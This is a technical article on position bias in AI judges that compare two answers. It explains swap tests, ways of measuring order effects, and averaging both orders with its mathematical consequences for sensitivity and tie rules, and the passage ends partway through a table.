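# Making AI judges order-invariant by averaging, and what the averaging conceals

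## Judges, swap tests and the size of order effects today

Developers who want to know which of two chatbots gives better answers often have another large language model (LLM) grade the answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and the grading model is the judge. Judges now rank models on leaderboards, supply the reward signal in training, and pick the best of several drafts before a user sees one.

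In a pairwise comparison, a common format for AI judges, the judge reads a question and two answers and names the better answer or, if the instructions allow it, calls a tie. The order of the answers has no bearing on their quality, yet many judges change their verdict when the answers are swapped. Engineers mostly respond by combining the verdicts from both orders into one. The combined verdict is the same in either order, so swapping the answers no longer reveals the fault.

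### One pair, two orders

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) illustrates the problem with two answers about decimals, "3.8 > 3.11" and "3.11 > 3.8". A tester sends the judge a prompt with the correct answer in place A and the wrong one in place B, then a second prompt with the same answers swapped. A judge that responds to the content replies "A" and then "B", choosing the same answer both times. If it replies "A" to both prompts, it has picked whichever answer came first.

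In a swap test, the judge compares the same two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. The result is a flip if the judge prefers a different answer after the swap, and the flip rate is the share of pairs that flip.

The swap test is an invariance test, a type of test that Ribeiro and colleagues formalised for language software in 2020. The tester changes something that should not matter and checks that the verdict stays the same. The tester compares the judge only with itself, so no correct answer is needed. This is a large practical advantage where people disagree about what the correct answer is. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that human annotators agreed on only 66% and 63% of items in two well-known preference datasets. Specialists do no better on hard material. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and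 colleagues, 2026), computer scientists who compared research proposals agreed with one another on overall quality in 56.8% of cases.

Feng and colleagues built a test suite without human labels, using 650 questions with six answers each. Their inconsistency scores for thirteen judges tracked results on two labelled benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89, so how often a judge contradicts itself gives some indication of its accuracy. Human raters also contradict themselves, on up to a third of pairs in the complex tasks.

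Swapping the display order is an unusually clean invariance test because it changes neither the pixels nor the wording, so there is no need to check that quality stayed the same. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, did need such a check when they tested judges of edited images by adding stickers, filters and watermarks. They used validator models and human inspectors to confirm that the additions had not changed the quality of the edit.

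### Three reasons for a verdict to change

A judge's verdict can change when two answers are swapped because the judge is biased towards one position, because the order affected its verdict on that particular pair, or because it would have changed its verdict even without the swap. Published figures often don't separate these causes.

Position bias is a systematic preference for an answer because of where it appears. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measure it by presenting every pair in both orders and taking the absolute difference between position A's share of wins and one half. A judge with no position bias scores 0, and one that always picks A scores 0.5.

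A judge can flip often without favoring either place overall. Suppose there are no ties, and let $a$ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks place A in both orders and $b$ the share on which it picks place B in both. The flip rate is $a + b$, but the position bias is $|a - b|/2$. A judge with $a = b = 10\%$ flips on 20% of pairs and has a position bias of zero.

Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, ran a commercial model named Jev on replications of political science studies. Jev changed its choice when the order was swapped on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. It leaned slightly towards the second-listed statement in the first study (by 0.036 on the probability scale) and had almost no lean in the second (0.003). They conclude that the effect probably depends on the question and is not a fixed trait of the model. Other judges do lean consistently in one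 direction, at least on one task. In the summary comparisons of *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-dependent results. It chose the second place in both orders in 794 of them and the first place in both orders in one.

A judge can also give a different verdict when sent the same prompt again. Jev picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated requests, so this inconsistency accounts for very little of its 8.5% flip rate. The five image judges of Huang and colleagues reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of their verdicts on an identical prompt, and the judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) differed about 40-fold in this kind of stability.

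To separate inconsistency from the effect of order, Lukassen and colleagues subtract one from the other. They send each original prompt twice and the changed prompt once. The consistency rate $CR$ is the share of verdicts that survive the repetition, and the robustness rate $RR$ is the share that survive the change. The excess is

$$E = (1 - RR) - (1 - CR) = CR - RR.$$

If a judge changes 15 of 100 verdicts when the answers are swapped and 9 of 100 when the same order is repeated, its excess is 6 points. A judge that tosses a coin looks unstable in a swap test, but its excess is about zero because it changes about as many verdicts on repetition.

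The measure can miss part of the effect. Suppose a judge picks a given answer with probability $p$ when that answer comes first and $q$ when it comes second, and each run is an independent draw. Swapping the order changes the verdict with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Repeating the same order changes it with probability $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$, averaged over the two orders. The excess of the first probability over the second is $(p-q)^2$. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, order moves the judge's probability by 30 points, but the excess is only 9 points. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the excess can understate the effect for an inconsistent judge. They regard the gap as small for their own judges, and the formula supports this, because when a judge nearly always repeats its verdict, $p$ and $q$ both lie near 0 or 1, and squaring their difference changes it little.

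A weaker check for position effects does not require sending the same prompt twice. If a judge has no position effect and picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time, two verdicts on the same pair disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. A flip rate above 50% therefore points to a judge that follows position. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives the derivation. The bound fails if the judge may also call ties, since a judge choosing at random among three verdicts would change its verdict two times in three.

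Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge that always answers "A" is perfectly reliable, but its verdicts give no information about the answers. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues evaluated, Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias, 0.192, despite a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

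### What the newest judges do

The most careful recent measurement is by Lukassen and colleagues, from October 2026. They took their material from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. The position test has 439 questions, ranging from code to role play, each with two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected in a public dataset. CALM always puts the preferred response first, which would make a judge biased towards the first position look accurate, so Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order. Every prompt told the judge to ignore the order of the responses.

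The test covered fifteen judges. Two were older language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five were language models from 2026: Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other eight, including Jev, were typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted option in a single pass and write no text. Lukassen and colleagues report a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval of the excess is above 5 points.

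The two older language models had excesses of 37 and 21 points. None of the five newer ones exceeded 6 points, and none met the criterion for a bias. All eight typed decision models met it. Jev had an excess of 8 points, and Tev1, the most affected, had 24. Six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on identical prompts, so order caused nearly all the changes in their swap tests. Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are retrained versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly reacts to order when it writes an explanation first. The design cannot show whether the effect returns because of the retraining, the missing explanation or the form of the request.

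Lukassen and colleagues call the excess on this test "position bias", but it also counts verdicts that change with order in no consistent direction. The figure of 6 also leaves out the rate at which a judge changes its verdicts when the same question is repeated in the same order. On the same questions, the 2026 language models repeated between 90.7% and 98.2% of their verdicts, so a judge that repeated 90.7% and had an excess of 6 points would change about 15% of its verdicts in an ordinary swap test.

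### Larger effects on other tasks

Several other 2026 studies report far more instability. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's reply. The average swap error was 31.4%, and the lowest was 24.4%. In Huang and colleagues' image-editing study, swapping the order reversed 60.9% of the verdicts of one judge, Qwen3.5, while repeating the same prompt changed only 10.5%. Chen and colleagues reran 500 comparisons of research ideas for each of eleven judges. Ten judges gave consistent verdicts in 70.6% to 92.5% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 45.0%.

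| Study | What the judge compares | Tie option | What the figure counts | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukassen and colleagues | preferred and rejected chatbot responses | no | changes beyond those on repetition | at most 6 points (2026 language models); up to 24 (typed decision models) |
| Huang and colleagues | two edits of one image | yes | all changes, with repetition reported separately | up to 60.9%, against 10.5% on repetition |
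| Ai and colleagues | one reply with the same advertisement in two places | yes | all changes | 31.4% on average |
| Chen and colleagues | two research proposals | yes | all changes | 7.5% to 29.4% for ten judges; 55.0% for GPT-4o |

How close the two answers are in quality probably explains a good part of the spread. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) provides the best evidence, using school texts and student essays that humans had already rated, so the quality gap within each pair was known. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and on 96% of the most distant quarter. Every judge tested showed the same pattern on both collections. Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each text has a strength $\theta$ and text $i$ beats text $j$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$,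 where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. When the strengths are nearly equal, this probability is close to one half, and a small push from the order is enough to decide the verdict. Typed decision models make this visible because they report probabilities. Pooled over most of the bias tests of Lukassen and colleagues, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, against 3% of those above 0.9.

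The two versions in each advertising pair are close because they contain the same reply and the same advertisement. Research proposals on which experts barely agree are close in another sense. Some test sets use close pairs on purpose, because obviously unequal answers would make any judge look consistent. The 29 pairs in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), for example, average 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

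Closeness does not explain everything, though. The pairs used by Lukassen and colleagues are not easy either. The 2026 language models they tested agreed with the dataset's label on only 72% to 80% of them, partly because some of the rejected responses may be as good as the preferred ones. Norman and colleagues found that the median flip rate rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on the harder JudgeBench, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell to 0.58 of its MT-Bench level. JudgeBench items have objectively correct labels, so perhaps a judge able to solve the problem sees a wide gap between two responses that most judges find hard to separate. If this guess is right, difficulty depends on both the judge and the pair.

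Tie options raise the figures more mechanically. Ai and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both count a move from "A" to "tie" as an error, which a judge that has to choose between two answers cannot make. A tie option can also lower the figures, because a judge that calls a tie in both orders counts as consistent. Ties cannot explain the 60.9%, since the identical prompts that gave 10.5% offered the same three verdicts.

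The choice of measure matters at least as much. The figures for advertising and research ideas include verdicts that would have changed if the same prompt had been sent again, while the excess leaves them out. Measures of lean toward one position can hide flips altogether. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench, nearly the lowest of their 21 judges. In *Tampered ML* (2026), where judges choose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw, the same model showed one of the most visible order effects. When it chose correctly in only one order, its written reasons for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so it was not guessing. The two results come from different tasks and different measures, so they need not conflict.

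Accuracy is just as poor a guide to order effects. In the research-idea comparisons, DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with the experts 67.8% of the time in one order and 67.2% in the other, yet only 71.3% of its verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. Accuracy barely changed because the swap turned about as many verdicts from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

The remaining possible explanation is the models themselves. Lukassen and colleagues tested newer language models than the other studies did and asked for a short explanation before the verdict, whereas Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of models that have it. The fall from 37 and 21 points to 6 or less is good evidence of improvement, because old and new judges saw the same 439 questions. It is weak evidence about advertisements or edited images, which those newer judges did not see. A convincing comparison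 would run the same judges on all of these tasks and send every prompt twice.

How much the remaining flips matter depends on how the judge is used. Brocai and Becker compared each judge's ranking of the texts with the human ranking. Consistency on distant pairs predicted the quality of the ranking well (a rank correlation of 0.90 over twelve combinations of judge and collection), while consistency over all pairs gave a correlation of 0.56, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. So someone ranking many texts of varied quality can tolerate a judge that flips on pairs of similar quality. A developer who uses a judge as a training signal can tolerate fewer flips, because the judge then compares several answers from one model, which are mostly close in quality. Feng and colleagues imitated that situation by drawing all six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Inconsistency was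 roughly 200% higher than with answers from models of varied strength, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep their preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

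## Judging both orders and averaging

Judging both orders and averaging, the usual remedy for order effects, dates from 2023 and was designed for judges that have since been replaced. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 in a single reply, and the prompt told it not to let the order affect its judgment. When the answers were swapped, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 46.3% of the questions and ChatGPT on 82.5%. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. GPT-4 changed its verdict on only 5.0% of the questions when Vicuna-13B faced Alpaca-13B, apparently a much weaker model, which was an early sign that verdicts change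 mostly when the two answers are close in quality.

Wang and colleagues proposed "Balanced Position Calibration", in which the judge sees every pair in both orders, each answer receives the average of its two scores, and the answer with the higher average wins. Lukassen and colleagues still recommend this approach for newer judges. They advise anyone using a typed decision model as a judge to ask in both orders and average the two probabilities.

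### Preference for an answer and preference for a place

Averaging works because a swap moves the answers and leaves the places where they are. Suppose the verdict is a number $v$, the margin in favor of place A. It is positive if the judge prefers the answer in place A and negative if it prefers the one in place B. The margin could be a difference between two scores or a position on a scale from "B much better" to "A much better". Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, split this margin into two parts. The preference for answer 1 over answer 2, $q$, travels with the answer, so it counts towards place A when answer 1 is there and against place A when answer 1 is in place B. The preference for place A, $b$, is the same in both orders. With answer 1 first in the forward order and second in the reversed order,

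$$v_{\text{fwd}} = q + b, \qquad v_{\text{rev}} = -q + b.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $b$, and adding them removes $q$:

$$q = \frac{v_{\text{fwd}} - v_{\text{rev}}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_{\text{fwd}} + v_{\text{rev}}}{2}.$$

Wang and colleagues' rule is the same calculation. Each answer's average contains one score from each place, so the difference between the two averages is exactly $q$.

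The result cannot depend on the order, whatever the raw judge does. Write $V(x, y)$ for the margin in favor of $x$ when $x$ comes first and $y$ second, and let the averaged judge compute

$$M(x, y) = \frac{V(x, y) - V(y, x)}{2}.$$

If someone hands the averaged judge the answers in the opposite order, it computes $M(y, x) = -M(x, y)$. The sign reverses because the number now measures the preference for $y$, and the winner stays the same. No property of $V$ enters the argument. A raw judge that always picks place A has the same margin in both orders, so its average is zero and every pair ends in a tie. A raw judge that always picks the longer answer goes on picking the longer answer. Neither averaged judge can flip. (A raw judge that varies on identical prompts can still give the averaged judge a different result on a second run, but that difference has nothing to do with order.)

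So order invariance needs no assumption about the judge. But in the equations for $q$ and $b$, $q$ is the judge's opinion of the answers with the effect of position removed only if position adds the same amount to the margin in both orders. The rest of this section depends heavily on how well that assumption holds.

### Averaging over a group of transformations

Swapping two answers is the simplest case of a general method. Take a set $G$ of changes to the prompt that should not matter. Suppose that it includes the option of changing nothing, that every change in the set can be undone by another, and that two changes in succession always amount to a single change from the set. Mathematicians call such a set a group. For two answers, the group consists of "leave them" and "swap them". For a prompt $x$ and a raw judge $f$, the averaged judge is

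$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} f(g x).$$

The formula applies each change $g$ to the prompt, queries the raw judge, translates the verdict back with $g^{-1}$ (after a swap, "A" means answer 2) and takes the mean. If the prompt has already been altered by a change $h$ from the group, the formula generates the same prompts in a different sequence, so the average favors the same answer.

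Averaging guarantees invariance only to the reorderings in the group being averaged over. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to choices among up to 20 options, using probabilities from ordinary open language models. It averages over rotations of the option list, which move every option along by the same number of places and return those at the end to the start. With two options, a swap is a rotation, so the guarantee covers it. On a yes-or-no task about detecting malicious instructions, the share of answers that changed when the options were reversed fell from 18.0% to zero, averaged over eight models. Accuracy rose only from 72.0% to 73.3%, with gains on three of the seven models where it changed. With 20 options, reversing the list is not a rotation, and a reversal still changed 13.8% of answers on a banking task and 18.3% on a task of sorting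 newsgroup posts, down from about 33% on both.

Some versions of the method require only that each option appear equally often in each position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) applies this to judges that choose from a list of described scores, where a simple swap is not enough. It uses orderings in which every score takes every position twice. This balance cancels a fixed preference for certain positions, but it doesn't guarantee exact invariance unless the orderings also form a group.

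### Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds

Some judges report a probability for each answer, and there are two natural ways to average it. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts them back. Log-odds are zero at a probability of one half and have no upper or lower limit, which makes them a convenient scale on which to add effects. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use them to extend the Bradley-Terry model with a position effect for each judge. The log-odds that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ are

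$$s_i - s_j \pm b,$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the strengths of the answers as the judge sees them. The sign of $b$ is positive when answer $i$ comes first and negative when it comes second.

Suppose answer 1 has a quality advantage of 1 and the judge has a first-place preference of 2, both in log-odds. Without the first-place preference, the judge would prefer answer 1 with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. With it, the log-odds of preferring answer 1 are $1 + 2 = 3$ when answer 1 comes first and $1 - 2 = -1$ when it comes second. The raw judge therefore usually picks whichever answer comes first.

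| | Log-odds for answer 1 | Probability that answer 1 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 comes first | 3 | 0.953 |
| Answer 1 comes second | −1 | 0.269 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 0.45 | 0.611 |
| Average of the two log-odds | 1 | 0.731 |
| Judge without a position preference | 1 | 0.731 |

Averaging the log-odds recovers the unbiased value because $b$ is added in one order and subtracted in the other, so it cancels. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are about 20.1 and 0.37, and their geometric mean is 2.72, which is a probability of 0.731. Zhang and colleagues prove the same result for any number of options. If each option's score is a content term plus a position term, then over a full set of rotations every option collects the same total from the positions, and that total cancels. Averaging probabilities lacks this property because the logistic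 curve bends, so adding an amount to the log-odds generally changes the probability by a different amount than subtracting it does.

For two answers, however, averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds always pick the same winner. Let $p_1$ be the probability that answer 1 wins when it comes first, and $p_2$ the probability that it wins when it comes second. The average probability is above one half exactly when $p_1 > 1 - p_2$. Taking log-odds of both sides shows that this is the same as the two log-odds having a positive sum, and so a positive average. This holds for any two probabilities, with or without an additive position effect. Following Lukassen and colleagues' advice to average probabilities therefore doesn't change the result when only the winner matters, and accuracy on pairwise comparisons can't show which average is better.

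The difference matters when someone uses the size of the number, for instance to rank many models from their win probabilities. Cai and colleagues point out that averaged probabilities generally do not fit a Bradley-Terry model. For example, with three answers of strength 2, 1 and 0 and the same judge with $b = 2$, the averaged probability has log-odds of 0.45 for each neighbouring pair and 1.05 for the best and worst answers. In a Bradley-Terry model the log-odds for the two neighbouring pairs would have to add up to 1.05, but they add up to 0.90, so no three strengths reproduce all three numbers. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate each judge's $b$ from the comparisons and rank by the strengths that remain after accounting for it.

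Many judges reply with a letter and no probability. A letter amounts to a probability of 0 or 1, which makes its log-odds infinite and unusable, so averaging letters over many pairs is equivalent to averaging probabilities. On a single pair, the letters from the two orders can only agree or disagree, and a disagreement usually counts as a tie.

### Why the averaged judge responds less to quality

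In the example, the averaged probability gives the better answer a smaller lead than an unbiased judge would, because the logistic curve is S-shaped. When two answers are equally good, this judge picks the one in first place with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, where the curve is already flattening. If the first answer improves by 1, its probability rises by only 7 points, to 0.953. If the second answer improves by 1 instead, its probability rises by 15 points, from 0.119 to 0.269. The average gain is 11 points, while an unbiased judge would move by 23 points, from 0.5 to 0.731.

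Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, a paper from September 2026, work out the size of this loss. They define a judge's sensitivity $\gamma$ as the rise in its log-odds for each unit of quality difference. If the quality difference is $x$, the probability averaged over both orders is

$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\gamma x + b) + \sigma(\gamma x - b)\right].$$

The slope of $\sigma$ at any point is $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$. At equal quality, $m(0) = \tfrac12$ and the slope of $m$ is $\gamma\,\sigma(b)(1 - \sigma(b))$. To convert a slope in probability into a slope in log-odds, one divides by $m(1 - m)$, which is one quarter here. The sensitivity of the averaged judge at equal quality is therefore

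$$4\gamma\,\sigma(b)\,(1 - \sigma(b)) = \gamma\,(1 - D^2), \qquad D = 2\sigma(b) - 1 = \tanh(b/2).$$

$D$ is the probability that the judge picks the answer shown first minus the probability that it picks the one shown second, when the two are equally good. In the example, $D = 0.881 - 0.119 = 0.762$, so $1 - D^2 = 0.42$ and the averaged judge has 42% of the sensitivity it would have without bias. The loss is smaller for wider gaps (the ratio is 0.45 at a gap of 1 and 0.53 at a gap of 2), but Liu and colleagues prove that some loss remains at every gap unless $b$ is zero.

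The loss of sensitivity is small until the bias becomes strong. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time has $D = 0.2$ and loses 4% of its sensitivity, while one that does so 90% of the time has $D = 0.8$ and loses 64%.

This loss doesn't change the winner of any pair, but it does change how a judge compares with other judges. Some ranking methods combine several judges and estimate each one's sensitivity. Analysts often take a low estimate as a sign that a judge is unreliable, and give that judge less weight or drop it. Under such a method, a judge that strongly prefers answers in one position looks as if it can hardly tell good answers from bad ones.

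Liu and colleagues tested their formula on public data in which 18 judges compared answers from 45 models to 990 questions. They used one set of questions to estimate each judge's position effect and each model's quality, and a separate set of 198 to estimate each judge's sensitivity twice, first ignoring position and then taking it into account. For the 15 judges with two usable estimates, the ratio of the first to the second closely followed $1 - D^2$. The correlation between the logarithms of the ratio and of $1 - D^2$ was 0.99. Taking position into account raised the estimate for Llama-4-Scout, which strongly prefers second place, from 0.36 to 0.67.

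This is good evidence that ignoring position has the effect on real verdicts that the formula predicts. It is weaker evidence that the higher sensitivity is the true one, because both estimates assume the same logistic model and nobody knows the true sensitivity of a real judge. Human votes give a partial check. On MT-Bench, the ranking without a position term put claude-v1 above GPT-4, and adding the term put GPT-4 first, in agreement with human voters. This corrected only one pair in a ranking of six models. The corrected scores also predicted individual human votes only slightly better.

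In the same data, using only pairs judged in both orders and averaging the verdicts kept 93% of the sensitivity estimated with a position term for the median judge. Llama-4-Scout kept 54% and gemma-3n-E4B kept 71%. Averaging therefore loses little sensitivity for most of these judges and much more for the few that strongly prefer one position.

### Correcting for the loss

The correction is to keep the two orders apart and let a statistical model estimate the position effect. Liu and colleagues model the log-odds that judge $k$ chooses the answer in place A as

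$$\gamma_k (s_A - s_B) + \beta_k,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the quality scores of the two competing models and $\beta_k$ is the judge's preference for place A, the same quantity as $b$ above. Their full version adds terms for the length of the answers and for answers from the judge's own model family. They fit all the scores, sensitivities and position effects together, counting a tie as half a win. With $\beta_k$ in the model, the curve no longer has to absorb the position preference by becoming flatter. The term reduced the error in predicting verdicts on unseen questions by 14% to 23% on the four datasets they tried. On three of the four, it changed which judges a rule of dropping the three least sensitive would remove.

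The model can only do this if the records keep the order in which the judge saw the answers. A log that stores only "answer 1 won", or only the average of the two verdicts, lacks that order. The data need not include both orders of every pair. Cai and colleagues derive the exact condition, which a ring of three answers illustrates. Suppose the judge compares answer 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1, and sees the first-named answer first each time. The log-odds are $s_1 - s_2 + b$, $s_2 - s_3 + b$ and $s_3 - s_1 + b$. Adding them cancels the strengths and leaves $3b$. Depending on the display orders, the sum is $3b$, $b$, $-b$ or $-3b$, so the position effect can be estimated from any such ring, provided the model is right and there are enough verdicts to estimate the probabilities.

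The correction puts sensitivities back on a common scale, but it can't supply information missing from the verdicts. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. In the fit with a position term, its estimated sensitivity on the separate questions was zero.

### When the position effect does not simply add

The additive model breaks down when a rating scale's fixed ends cut off the margin. Gondara and colleagues used five verdicts, from "B much better" at −2 to "A much better" at +2, and note that the split into $q$ and $b$ treats the steps as equal and can be distorted near the ends. Suppose a judge has $q = 1$ and $b = 2$. The forward margin should be 3 but is capped at 2, while the reversed margin is $-1 + 2 = 1$. The estimate is then $q = (2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$, half the true preference. With $b = 3$, both margins are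 2, so the estimate is zero and averaging produces a tie between answers the judge would otherwise tell apart. The same can happen with Wang and colleagues' scores from 1 to 10 if both answers are good enough to score near the top.

A position effect that depends on the content is more troublesome, because it can change the winner. It is harmless if $b$ merely differs from one question to the next, as it seems to do for Jev. Both orders of a pair share the question, so $b$ cancels within the pair (a fit that assumes a single $b$ per judge would still be slightly off). Trouble begins if the push towards first place depends on which of the two answers is there. Call the push $b_1$ when answer 1 is in first place and $b_2$ when answer 2 is, and let $d$ be the judge's preference for answer 1 apart from position. Then

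$$v_{\text{fwd}} = d + b_1, \qquad v_{\text{rev}} = -d + b_2, \qquad \frac{v_{\text{fwd}} - v_{\text{rev}}}{2} = d + \frac{b_1 - b_2}{2}.$$

Half the difference between the two pushes stays in the average. In the earlier example, $d = 1$ and answer 1 gets a push of 2 when it comes first. Suppose answer 2 gets a push of 5 when it comes first, perhaps because its impressive opening works best when nothing precedes it. The average is then $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and answer 2 wins. The averaged judge gives this wrong verdict in either order.

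The two verdicts alone are not enough to detect the error, because a judge that really prefers answer 2 by 0.5 and has a constant first-place preference of 3.5 produces the same margins, 3 and 4. Longer lists make it possible to test whether position effects are additive. In Zhang and colleagues' 20-option tasks, reversing the list after full averaging changed between 14% and 18% of the answers. It would have changed none if the position effects had been additive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it matters which options are next to each other, since the model reads each option in the context of the others. The two answers in a pairwise comparison are always next to each other, but the judge still reads the second in the context of the first.

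### Both orders for each pair or a random order

Many evaluations show the judge each pair once, in a random order. Over a large collection, this gives the same expected win rate as judging both orders, because the position preference favors each answer in about half the comparisons. For the judge in the example, answer 1 would win about 61% of these comparisons if every pair had the same quality gap. Each single verdict still carries the whole bias, so the winner of a given pair depends largely on the random order. This is a problem when someone uses individual verdicts, for example to choose which draft to send to a user. Judging both orders and averaging makes the result for every pair exactly order-invariant.

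Random assignment also rarely produces a perfect balance, and the remaining imbalance can cause a large error. For a judge with a sensitivity of 1 and a first-place preference of 1 in log-odds, Liu and colleagues calculate that an analysis without a position term estimates a sensitivity of 0.53 if the better answer comes first in 40% of the comparisons. With an even split, the formula above gives about 0.79 for close pairs. Equal totals for places A and B don't prevent this error if particular match-ups are unbalanced, such as when a strong model usually comes second against weak ones and first against its equals.

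Assigning positions by a fixed rule is worse than assigning them at random. Gondara and colleagues ran a tournament among the answers to each question, and the answer listed earlier was always in position A. Although list order was almost unrelated to quality, when there were four answers one judge selected the last in the list 44.6% of the time, and another selected the first 67.5% of the time. Without a position effect, each figure would be about 25%.

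Judging both orders can also reduce noise. Suppose an analyst has 200 calls to the example judge and every pair contains equally good answers. If 200 pairs each get one call in a random order, the measured win rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If 100 pairs each get both orders, the standard error is 2.3 points, because the position preference favors each answer in a pair once instead of favoring one at random. The advantage shrinks when pairs vary a lot in quality, since 200 pairs sample that variety better than 100.

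Wang and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison of one order with both on real answers, because they scored all their single-order methods with random orders and averaged over 100 runs. With six sampled scores per answer in one order, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority verdict on 60.9% of the questions. With three samples in each order, it agreed on 62.5%. For ChatGPT the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. These differences amount to one to three questions out of 80, too few to establish a gain in accuracy. The original prompt gave 52.7% for GPT-4 and 44.4% for ChatGPT, and most of the improvement over it came from asking for an explanation before the scores and sampling several times.

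## Counting a changed verdict as a tie

Zheng and colleagues, who published MT-Bench in 2023, used a rule for judges that reply with a letter and no probability. As Huang and colleagues describe it, an answer wins only if the judge picks it in both orders, and every other outcome counts as a tie.

Huang and colleagues also use a lenient variant for judges that may call ties themselves. If one order gives a winner and the other gives a tie, the lenient variant keeps the winner. The two versions differ only in that case:

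| Verdicts in the two orders | Tie rule | Lenient variant |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 wins both | answer 1 | answer 1 |
| Answer 1 wins one, the other is a tie | tie | answer 1 |
| Each answer wins once | tie | tie |
| Both are ties | tie | tie |

The lenient variant applies the previous section's averaging to bare verdicts. A win for answer 1 counts as 1, a win for answer 2 as −1 and a tie as 0, and the sign of the average gives the lenient verdict. Both variants are order-invariant, as averaging is.

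### When a judge's verdicts disagree

The log-odds model of the previous section predicts which pairs end in a tie. With a preference $q$ for answer 1 and $b$ for the first place, the log-odds for answer 1 are $q + b$ in one order and $q - b$ in the other. A deterministic judge picks answer 1 whenever its log-odds are positive, so it picks the same answer in both orders exactly when the two numbers have the same sign, which requires

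$$|q| > |b|.$$

The pair ends in a tie if the quality margin is smaller than the position bias. The earlier example, with $q = 1$ and $b = 2$, is therefore a tie, although averaging picks answer 1.

When a judge samples its verdicts from its probabilities, the two verdicts can still match by chance. In the example, both favor answer 1 with probability $0.953 \times 0.269 = 0.256$ and both favor answer 2 with probability 0.035. The remaining 71% of cases count as ties.

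When such a judge does agree with itself, the position bias has no influence on which answer wins. The odds that two agreeing verdicts favor answer 1 are the product of the odds in the two orders:

$$e^{q+b} \cdot e^{q-b} = e^{2q}.$$

With $q = 1$ the odds are 7.4 to 1, so 88% of the agreed verdicts favor answer 1. The same is true of an unbiased judge with the same $q$ that answers twice, but it agrees with itself on 61% of such pairs, compared with 29% for the biased judge. So if position effects are additive, the only effect of position bias under the tie rule is to reduce decisiveness, the share of pairs on which a judging procedure names a winner.

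### What a tie can mean

A tie under this rule can have three causes. The judge may detect no difference between the answers, it may detect a difference smaller than its position bias, or its verdict may have changed by chance, as it would have if the same question were asked twice. The two verdicts look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A real tie needs none, correcting the position bias helps in the second case, and more calls help in the third.

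Repeating prompts in the same order shows how much chance contributes. If a judge changes 15% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% on repetition, chance would explain more than half of its ties. In Huang and colleagues' image-editing study, qwen3-vl-32b-instruct, a sixth judge added as a replication, reversed 45.5% of its verdicts after a swap but only 1.2% on repetition, so chance explains hardly any of those reversals.

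More calls per pair give a finer breakdown. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts in groups of four. For each group they drew two differently worded versions of the judging instructions and used each with the candidates in both orders. A candidate won if it received more votes than any other outcome. They call two votes for each candidate a pure tie.

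Two votes each can arise in six ways:

| Pattern behind a 2–2 vote | Ways | What it points to |
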